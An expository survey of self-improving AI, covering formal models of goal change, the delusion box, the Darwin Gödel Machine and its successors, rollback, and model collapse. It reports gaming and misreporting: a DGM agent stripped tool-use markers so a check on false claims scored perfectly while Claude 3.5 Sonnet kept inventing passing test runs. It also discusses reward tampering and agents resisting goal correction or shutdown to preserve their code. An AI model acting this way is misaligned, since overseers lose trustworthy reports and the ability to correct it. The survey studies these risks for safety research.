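The regress does not arise for a system that only needs a complete description of its own code. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own source code. It contains a template of itself with a gap in it, and instructions that print the template with a copy of the template in the gap. Because the program uses the same template as the text to print and the text to insert, it needs no further description of itself. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann used this device in a design for a machine that could build a copy of itself: one part follows the instructions on a tape, and another copies the tape without interpreting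 it. Schmidhuber uses the same device when he includes a description of the initial software among the Gödel machine's axioms.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace these cases to a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e):

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

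where φₑ stands for what program e computes. If f turns a program into one that prints it, e is a quine. If f turns a program into one that simulates it for at most T steps, then e simulates itself for at most T steps. The limit keeps the simulation from running for ever. The nesting is shallow as well. Suppose that each simulated step costs ten real ones and that T is a million. The simulated copy then gets through 100,000 steps of its own simulation, the copy inside that one 10,000, and after six levels only a single step is left.

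Yampolskiy's argument about memory holds for complete prediction. A system generally can't store its entire current state and have memory to spare, or simulate its own future faster than that future happens. If a program could always predict its next choice, a programmer could make it do the opposite, and the prediction would be wrong. The Gödel machine has a small version of the same limit, because some parts of its memory change while it reads them, although it can sometimes deduce their contents.

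Self-improvement usually requires much less than complete prediction. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time the change takes, without calculating the utility of either option. Eurisko's better results with short pieces of code suggest that the layout of a system's code also affects how well the system can understand itself. It therefore seems to be an open question, for any particular design, whether self-understanding keeps pace with growth.

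Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible, but it depends on two meanings of "can't". The proof starts with a program that can't solve problem X. If the program rewrites itself and then solves X, it could solve X after all, which contradicts the starting assumption. But a program that can't solve X now may be able to solve it after a rewrite, just as a student who can't do calculus today may learn it by next year.

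A forum post, *The Structural Singularity of Self-Optimizing AI*, goes further and predicts collapse. It hypothesises that an AI that improves itself through prediction begins to predict its own workings, creating ever deeper loops of optimisation. Eventually the "recursive load" exceeds the system's capacity to stabilise itself, and it fails from within, perhaps silently. The post mentions five stages from stable optimisation to collapse but includes no data and no measure of load or capacity. It also recommends bounded recursion as a safeguard, and a cap like the T-step limit shows that self-modelling can be bounded. A system without a cap could waste its resources modelling itself, much as a badly written program gets stuck in an endless loop, but the post doesn't show that every self-optimising system must have this design fault.

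Self-reference can lead an agent into error even without a regress. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and can reason about its own code. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, since the agent would get $5 and, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, and given enough time to search, it takes the $5. The agent makes this mistake despite knowing its own code completely and reasoning validly throughout, and further thought doesn't correct it.

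### Self-reference in current language models

Zhang and colleagues ask how close large language models are to the self-knowledge that these formal designs require. They define introspection as a system's ability to model its own processing, use the model to predict its behaviour, compare the predictions with what happens, and modify itself accordingly. They conjecture that only a system above some threshold of introspection can keep improving itself without human help, while systems below it stop improving or get worse. In their formal model, they prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, and that their construction is equivalent to a Gödel machine in a defined sense. They have not proved that the threshold exists, and they have no scale for measuring it.

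Zhang and colleagues conclude from their review of the evidence that current models have only "quasi-introspection". The models monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings or the authority to change them. Possible causes they suggest include incomplete access, limited computational depth, and the way a model processes each input in one direction through its layers. They stress that this conclusion is about present architectures and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

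In one study, a well-known method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers stopped helping after a few rounds. In another, models without outside feedback often failed to correct their own reasoning, and their answers sometimes got worse. Both studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

Self-description adds a risk, because a system that contains both working code and a description of it has to keep the two in agreement. Zhang and colleagues consider such systems especially vulnerable to random damage. In von Neumann's design, an error on the tape becomes part of the next machine. If the error affects the machinery for copying or building, reproduction may stop. If it affects some additional function, every later machine inherits the change, whether useful or harmful.

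Practical self-improving systems have dropped the Gödel machine's requirement for proof. The ones that Zhang and colleagues survey rely instead on statistical estimates or scores from external tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it edits its own code.

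## Formal models of agents that can change their own goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any rational agent would protect its goals, even without the Gödel machine's requirement for proof before self-modification. An agent judges a proposed change of goals by its current goals. If its later self pursues something else, those goals will probably be met less well, so it refuses the change.

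*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a web summary of the argument, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The summary also mentions some exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and one facing destruction might accept new goals that kept part of the old ones. In both cases, the agent still judges by its current goals and chooses the lesser loss.

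### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a mathematical model. At each time step, the agent acts and chooses the utility function or the policy (its rule for picking actions) that it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts utility k steps ahead by a factor of γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The most total discounted utility an agent can expect is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

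The agent always picks the option with the highest expected value, so its behaviour depends on how its designers define value. Everitt and colleagues compare three definitions:

| Agent | Utility function it applies to future events | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Current or future | Seeks to change its goals |
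| Ignorant | The one it has now | Current | Indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will really have by then | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent submits the command because this gives it the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), in every possible future. It then has no reason to play good chess. Everitt and colleagues think that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to collect its utility, and might be hard to stop. In a milder case, it would not care whether people shut it down.

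An ignorant agent predicts its future as if it would keep following its current policy, whatever it does to its own code, so it rates all self-modifications as equally good, including ruinous ones. Designers typically get this kind of agent if they assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the agent itself.

A realistic agent refuses the command because it predicts that a later self with a fixed utility of 1 would win fewer games. For the proof, suppose the current policy is optimal under the original utility function. Switching to a policy that would act worse in a situation the agent might actually meet lowers the value of the current choice, so an optimal policy never makes that switch. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to every later one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only for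 a strict gain. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

The theorem requires the agent to choose perfectly from the start and to know what each self-modification will do. It also requires that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world not depend on the modifications.

As with the Gödel machine, "harmless" means harmless according to the original utility function. If the designers specified that function badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also stop exploring its environment if exploration lowers its expected utility, even though it needs to explore to find out that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

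### The delusion box

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports a high reward without a win. Ring and Orseau (*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, 2011) had already studied such tampering using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another.

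A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward signal that arrives with its observations, so it programs the box to deliver the top reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it believes with probability P that it has such a box, and that it expects an average reward of r per step without using one. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

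P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is about 67% if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9. An agent that does well without cheating needs more confidence before it cheats, but the threshold stays below 100% for any r below 1.

Ring and Orseau also consider agents with other aims. A goal-seeking agent forges the observations that count as success if this is quicker than achieving the goal. A prediction-seeking agent feeds itself an easily predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the more complex world outside from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for general AI. However, an agent that only wants to learn has no interest in any other task that people give it.

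Requiring proof would not prevent the cheating. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could also use the box, since false rewards raise its expected total just as real ones do. Omohundro, by contrast, expected almost all systems to protect their measurement of utility from corruption. The disagreement depends on what the utility function refers to. An agent that values winning actual games needs accurate sensors, but one that values the reward signal itself does not.

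A self-rewarding agent may still protect itself if it can be damaged. Nothing can damage the agent in the basic model, but Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's program is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to 0, so the agent keeps its false rewards only as long as its code stays intact. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to preserve its code. It neglects its designers' task, but it can still watch for threats because it only has to forge the reward part of its observations.

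Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more likely to neglect their upkeep, because using the delusion box generally requires them to replace what they observe, which blinds them to danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Much of their argument is informal, and their agents have unlimited computing power and plan well ahead. A more short-sighted agent might skip maintenance even if it could see the need for it, because the benefit comes later.

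### Slightly wrong choices and exponential damage

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) modelled realistic, nearly perfect agents with four kinds of imperfection, each of limited size. For each kind, they calculated the worst-case loss in the value still attainable from step t onwards. They measured this loss at step t, without discounting it back to the start.

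| Imperfection | Worst-case loss from step t onwards | Grows with t? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices are worth up to ε less than the best ones | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | Yes |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
| It discounts by γ when the correct factor is a larger γ* | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | No |

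An agent with wrong utilities, wrong beliefs or too much impatience still chooses perfectly by its own standard, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to it. No successor it picks will be worse by that standard. The standard stays wrong by the same amount, so the loss doesn't grow.

The loss can still be large from the beginning. If the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, the formula gives a worst-case loss of about 87% of the maximum value. An agent using 0.9 prefers seven good steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by good ones forever.

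An agent that chooses imperfectly can pick a successor that chooses even worse. The first version's choice can lose at most ε in value, measured at step 1. Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at step 1. The agent can therefore accept a loss at step t of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This limit grows exponentially with t until it covers all the value the agent could lose.

In a small example adapted from the proof, an agent with γ = 0.9 gets a utility of 1 for each step in which it works and 0 for each step in which it is idle, so working for ever is worth 10. Version 1 works and installs version 2, which works and installs version 3, and so on up to version 50. Version 51 is idle and installs another idle version, as does every version after it. At step 1, this plan is worth only 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05, less than working for ever. An agent whose choices can be up to 0.06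 worse than the best plan could therefore adopt it.

| Steps completed | Value lost from then on (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 1.22 |
| 40 | 3.49 |
| 50 | 10 |

If every version had stayed within 0.06 of the best choice at the time it acted, the loss would never have exceeded 0.06. But the first 50 versions work perfectly, so a test of current performance would detect no fault until version 51 took over. With γ at 0.99 and an error of the same relative size, the collapse could come only after more than 500 steps.

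The bound is also an average over possible histories, so the same agent could accept a successor that has a 0.5% chance of encountering an event that permanently stops it from working. The successor would work perfectly otherwise.

The damage in this model comes from discounting, which makes a distant disaster look negligible when the agent chooses, rather than from accumulating copying errors, as in Yampolskiy's argument about hidden bugs. People who cared only about discounted value would have lost almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues reply that designers may use discounting only because planning for the far future is too hard to compute, while still caring what happens then.

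Tětek and colleagues' results describe the worst case, so not every imperfect agent will necessarily deteriorate this way. In their model, the agent can make any modification at any time, and no human can correct it. They point out that being aware of its own imperfection would not necessarily make an agent more careful, because its reasoning about the imperfection would be subject to the same error.

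### The utility-learning tension

An agent can also lose the conditions it needs for learning, even if its goals stay the same. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which a change may raise an agent's utility on the evidence it has while making the agent less able to learn reliably from that evidence.

One example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. Each time it raises the polynomial's degree, it can fit its data at least as well as before, so the change may look like an improvement. But polynomials of degree 9 can reproduce any labelling of ten points, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that the agent will classify an eleventh correctly.

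The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Let G be the set of all predictors that the agent could reach through changes its utility function would lead it to accept. Wang and colleagues prove that G is learnable if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

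Here "learnable" means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best predictor in G, whatever the source of the data. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, that each prediction is either right or wrong, and that the agent modifies one kind of component at a time. It ignores computing time. The agent makes a change only after proving that its utility will rise immediately. Unlike a Gödel machine, it doesn't have to prove anything about later effects.

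The theorem does not show that self-improving agents will lose the ability to learn. To prove that an agent would keep expanding without limit, Wang and colleagues have to assume that its utility function directly rewards greater capacity and that it never runs out of changes that add capacity without worsening the fit. Even an agent that lost the guarantee could still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory would predict.

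A proposed safeguard called Two-Gate accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The change must reduce error on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep the agent within a fixed family of predictors of limited capacity. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes. To improve further, it would need a larger family of predictors and enough additional data to justify using it.

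The safeguard works only if the agent can't weaken it. Wang and colleagues say designers must either protect the tests or apply similar tests to any change in them. They do not claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which each new set of tests needs protection too. Lenat faced the same problem with Eurisko, whose rules could rewrite any safeguard he added.

### Systems with learned goals

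The formal models of goal change all include a utility function that designers can write down separately from the rest of the agent. A language model has no such component. Training shapes its weights as a whole, and an edit that improves a skill may also shift whatever goals the model has. Nobody can currently identify those goals from the weights and confirm that the model would use them to evaluate a proposed edit. This makes it hard to tell whether a real system meets the conditions for harmless self-modification.

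The model of Everitt and colleagues also largely excludes ordinary training. They treat a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm as following one policy throughout, even though its behaviour changes as it learns. Goal drift during such training would therefore not count as self-modification, and their theorem does not rule it out. They also warn that a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change with learning would want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. In a partly trained system, goal preservation could make half-learned goals permanent.

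The result of Tětek and colleagues seems more relevant because real systems choose imperfectly. Developers who select a new version by its score on short tests also give little weight to what it will do much later, which resembles heavy discounting. A small error in choosing a successor could therefore plausibly introduce a serious fault that appears only later. There is no reason to expect the exponential rate to apply to real systems, particularly while people can still inspect and correct each version.

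*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) questions how long such correction would keep working. It applies the utility-learning tension to developers' methods for making AI systems safe, including training on human feedback and guardrails that operate while a system runs. If self-modification lets a system's capacity grow without limit, a finite amount of correction may no longer generalise to new situations. A system that makes itself resistant to updates could make feedback "toothless".

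This idea goes further than the theorem. The theorem shows only that a guarantee covering every possible source of data is lost, and it doesn't predict how a particular model will respond to correction. Researchers could test the idea by giving the same corrections to successive versions of a self-modifying agent and measuring how well each version applies them to new cases.

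## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests whether the changes helped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, presented it as a practical relative of Schmidhuber's design. They dropped the requirement for proof because in practice nobody can prove that a change to an agent built on a language model will improve it. A tool for running tests might help one agent and confuse another. The system is named after Darwin because it produces variants, tests them and makes further variants from the ones that work. No person judged the individual changes, so the experiment comes closer than Eurisko did to showing what happens when a program edits itself without daily repairs.

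### One round of self-modification

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, often called scaffolding, which gives the model its instructions and tools and controls the order of the steps. The DGM rewrites the scaffolding but does not change the model's weights. Its first version had only two tools, one that ran commands and one that could view or overwrite only whole files.

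Each round goes as follows:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive, which holds every working version so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a programmer.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on its own code. The result is a child agent.
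4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it doesn't run, or can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
5. A child that still works joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The more promising children attempt more tasks, so that their scores are more reliable.

The chance that a version becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

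The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours versions that the system has rarely used. A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. An unused version that solves 20% gets 0.047, so the two are about equally likely to be the next parent.

The agents cannot change the language models, the tests, the archive, the instructions to o1 or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues imagine a later system that rewrites its own training script to update its model, but they did not attempt this because training a model takes so much computing power.

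### What 80 rounds achieved

The main experiments ran for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, the run took about two weeks, and the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the gain on the small set therefore did not carry over. Some shrinkage is normal when a system picks its best version by a noisy score.

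The DGM made sensible changes. It gave its editing tool the ability to show selected lines and replace an exact piece of text. It also began attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements depended on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But when they used the same model in the agents from the Polyglot run, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. They treat both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, though the second supports this only weakly.

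*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports an information leak in how the DGM's experimental set-up handled coding tasks, which also casts some doubt on the tests. The models in the original experiments may not have exploited the leak, however.

### Building only on the latest version

Zhang and colleagues tested what the archive contributes by running a variant that always modified the most recent working version of itself. They also ran a variant that always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, and another in which the original agent made every edit, so the editor never improved.

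| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents still able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always builds on its latest working self | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always builds on the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

Without the archive, the system gained three percentage points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. It did discard children that could no longer edit code, so a completely broken child could not end the run. The problem was that it had to accept children that still worked, but less well. Suppose a change makes the editing tool occasionally put text in the wrong place. The agent passes the basic check and becomes the only parent. It then writes its successor with the faulty tool, which makes further mistakes more likely and the tool harder to repair.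 The decline may show in the scores, but the system has no earlier version to go back to.

Always building on the best scorer closes about 62% of the gap between the second row and the first on SWE-bench, and 67% on Polyglot. Most of the archive's benefit therefore seems to come from being able to return to a good version, though the rest may come from keeping mediocre ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a rule that rejected every decline would have ended that lineage.

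Even in the full system, about half of all self-edits produced a broken agent. With one new agent per round, 51.3% means 41 working agents out of 80, and 32.5% means 26. If every edit had the full system's failure rate and nothing could undo a failure, the chance that ten edits in a row would all work would be about 1 in 800. In the experiment, these failures wasted only computing time because the first ten tasks exposed them. Like Eurisko's visible bugs, they don't show how often undetected faults occur.

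The version without an archive produced broken child agents exactly as often as the original agent did. This suggests that its editing skill stagnated, so it is a poor example of a system that decays until it collapses. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Chance may explain the small differences in the table, but a gap of 24 or 27 points is hard to explain that way.

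### The agent that disabled a check on false claims

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made false claims about its work when it had a very long record to read. It would write out a fake test run, with results, and report that every test had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for a remedy, replacing the usual score with a new one.

The check relied on markers that the agent's program added to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding these imitations, and up to one more if the model used tools every time the program called it.

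In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried measures such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent reached the maximum of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the check could no longer detect the model's false claims, which continued.

Like Eurisko's self-crediting rule, this edit raised a score by corrupting the record it was based on. Zhang and colleagues had taken more care than Lenat had at first. They hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that cheating was more frequent when they did not. But the agent could still defeat the check without seeing it, by editing the code that contained the markers, which shows that protecting a test also requires protecting the evidence it uses.

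The cheating agent scored higher than the other one. The archive records every code change, so people could see what the agent had done, but only if they checked. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents from their experiments. An agent's safety can also decline through its memory or further training, with no change to its code.

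### Judging a version by its descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that a version that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that coding scores often do not match the ability to self-improve, so the best-scoring version does not always produce the best descendants. They propose judging a version by the scores of its descendants, and call a version and all its descendants a clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley.

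For example, suppose that version A solves 40% of its tasks and its descendants average 30%, while version B solves 30% and its descendants average 45%. Selection by score favours A, but selection by clade favours B because its descendants do better. A version like A might result from a change that raises the score on the current tests but makes the code harder to modify.

The system does not know in advance how well a clade will do, so, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it keeps a probability distribution for each clade's success rate, draws a random value from each distribution, and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets another trial. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run value of every clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel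 machine. A real system can only estimate these values from the descendants it has produced so far.

Tětek and colleagues showed that a successor can work perfectly for many steps before a bad choice takes effect. Judging a version by its descendants gives such a fault more time to appear. But the descendants face the same kind of test, so a fault that never lowers a coding score goes undetected. The method also requires running a line of versions for a while before judging the first one, which is harmless in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) but could be harmful elsewhere.

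Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3% for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues. These systems ran on different language models, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the progress came from better self-modification.

### Agents that edit the way they improve

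In the DGM, o1 decides what to improve by following fixed instructions. This works for coding because the test and the self-modification need similar skills. But an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes in one program, and let the agents edit both.

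They ran each version of the system five times on two tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. With the archive, the median accuracy on papers was 71.0% after 100 rounds. The first agent had scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format. Without the archive, each new agent replaced its predecessor and the median stayed at zero, although some runs did much better. The robot scores were 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. These repeated trials are evidence that archives, which helped the DGM with coding, also help in other fields.

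Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents had become better at making improvements by moving the evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure, the part of the program that makes changes, and ran it for 50 rounds. The evolved procedure raised accuracy from zero to a median of 63.0%, whereas the original procedure had a median gain of zero. Transferring only the evolved procedure, without the part that did the earlier tasks, worked almost as well.

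In their July 2026 paper on introspection, Jiang Zhang and colleagues judged that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. The transfer result is some evidence of such a gain in an experiment, but it doesn't show that gains speed up. When the evolved programs and a fresh one each modified themselves for 200 rounds on the grading job, the evolved programs reached 64.0% and the fresh one reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

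One of the agents' own innovations was a memory for storing notes for later versions. Notes from one run record that version 64 judged 61% of papers correctly. A later change overcorrected, and version 66 accepted 94% of papers while its accuracy fell to 52%. The agent identified the overcorrection in its notes, rewrote the instructions with explicit grounds for rejection, and set a target of 62–64% for the repair. It had noticed the decline because it could compare its scores with earlier ones from the same test.

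In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the choice of parents outside the agents' control, partly to prevent the agents from gaming the evaluation. They would like later systems to modify some of these parts, and in preliminary experiments they let the agents edit the rule for choosing parents.

Other recent projects change different parts of the process. The Mendel Gödel Machine improves the editing step. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that earlier systems usually based a change on one agent's attempt at one task, and it uses controlled comparisons between agents instead. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI improves its search strategy and leaves the coding agent unchanged. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closest to making the tests themselves editable. As *Self Improvement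 via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes, it evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent, and the reviewer provides an early assessment before the full Polyglot test.

### Rollback for a system that never stops

A faulty version could do little damage in these experiments. The DGM's agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and nobody used them for real software development. Researchers could return to an earlier version at any time, because the archive kept the old versions and nothing outside the experiments depended on the new ones.

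A system that acts continuously could keep part of this protection by testing each successor in a sandbox while the current version keeps working, but the test would have to resemble the real job closely enough to expose the fault. Some agents modify themselves without a separate test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which alters its own scaffolding, especially its tools, while it is running, so a bad tool can affect real work before anyone has evaluated it.

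Rollback also restores only what the archive contains. It can bring back last month's code, but it can't recall messages, reverse every payment or repair equipment that the faulty version damaged. If the faulty version wrote false conclusions into a shared memory, the restored version may read them and repeat the mistake. Recovery is harder when a fault is found late. A system that makes ten changes a day and discovers a fault after 30 days has about 300 later changes to discard or check, and other systems may already rely on some of them. If the fault is in the language model that all the versions share, the archive contains no clean version to restore.

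Letting the system edit its own tests creates a more basic problem, because someone or something has to notice a fault before rolling back a change. Once a change weakens the tests, worse versions can pass, as Yampolskiy feared. The marker case suggests that this can happen without any change to the test code. Keeping the tests completely fixed also has a drawback, since a capable system may outgrow them or learn to exploit their gaps.

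Some designs fall between fixed and freely editable tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes that AIDE², a 2026 system, keeps a change to itself only after an evaluation that it cannot see. The Red Queen Gödel Machine limits changes in its evaluators to separate periods, so that the criteria don't change constantly. Designers could also require a new test to agree with the old one on known good and bad versions from the archive before it takes effect. That would catch a test that no longer detected familiar faults, but not one that missed a new kind.

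Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of a system and halt it. In the DGM, the loop that runs the tests and keeps the archive is already separate from the agents, and people can stop it. If an AI singleton could rewrite that loop, one faulty edit might disable both the current version and the mechanism for restoring an earlier one.

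## Models that learn from their own output

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the program around a language model without changing the model's weights. An AI that also trains its successors may train them largely on its own output, since a model can produce text, solutions and practice problems much faster than people can. Errors in that output then become part of what the next version learns.

The best-studied consequence is model collapse. When each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output, rare cases disappear from the output first. Later, it loses most of its variety and barely resembles the original data.

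### Nine generations of imitation Wikipedia

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each 64-token block of the training text. The researchers trained the next generation on these continuations, which together made a dataset as large as the original. They ran each experiment five times.

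With no original data after the first generation, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. The two results are not fully comparable, because the runs with original data also made ten passes through the data instead of five.

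Later generations wrote more and more text that the first model would have rated as highly probable, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition made the models worse. Total collapse is a mathematical result about what happens after unlimited generations, and a model with a perplexity of 28 is still far from useless, since OPT-125m scored 115 before its extra training on the Wikipedia articles.

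### Why variety shrinks

Chance alone can remove a rare kind of output from the training data. Suppose one output in 1,000 is of a particular kind and the next generation is trained on 1,000 samples. The probability that the samples include none of that kind is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Later generations that learn only from their predecessors cannot recover a kind of output that has been lost. Shumailov and colleagues show that when there are finitely many possible outputs, this process ends with models that produce only one output, even if every generation copies the frequencies in its sample perfectly.

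The loss is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, the bell curve. Each generation draws M samples from the current curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because that mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, the fitted variance is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After n generations, the expected variance is

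E[σₙ²] = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × σ₀²

where σ₀² is the original variance. With M = 100, about 37% remains after 100 generations. With M = 1,000, the same loss takes about 1,000 generations.

This average overstates how much variance a typical lineage keeps, because a few lineages in which the variance grows pull it up. The median lineage keeps only about 13% of the original variance. The mean also drifts, because each generation estimates the previous mean with a small error. After 100 generations, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from the original mean.

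Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Random gains and losses of equal percentage do not cancel when they multiply, so a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the starting value.

### Keeping the original data

These calculations assume that each generation throws away all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when the data accumulate instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on a set of simple children's stories, had each generation write a new set of the same size, and either replaced the old stories or added the new ones to them. Replacement raised the error on test stories from generation to generation. With accumulation, the error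 stayed level or fell. The larger dataset was not the whole reason, since a purely synthetic dataset that grew just as fast still led to decline, only more slowly. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

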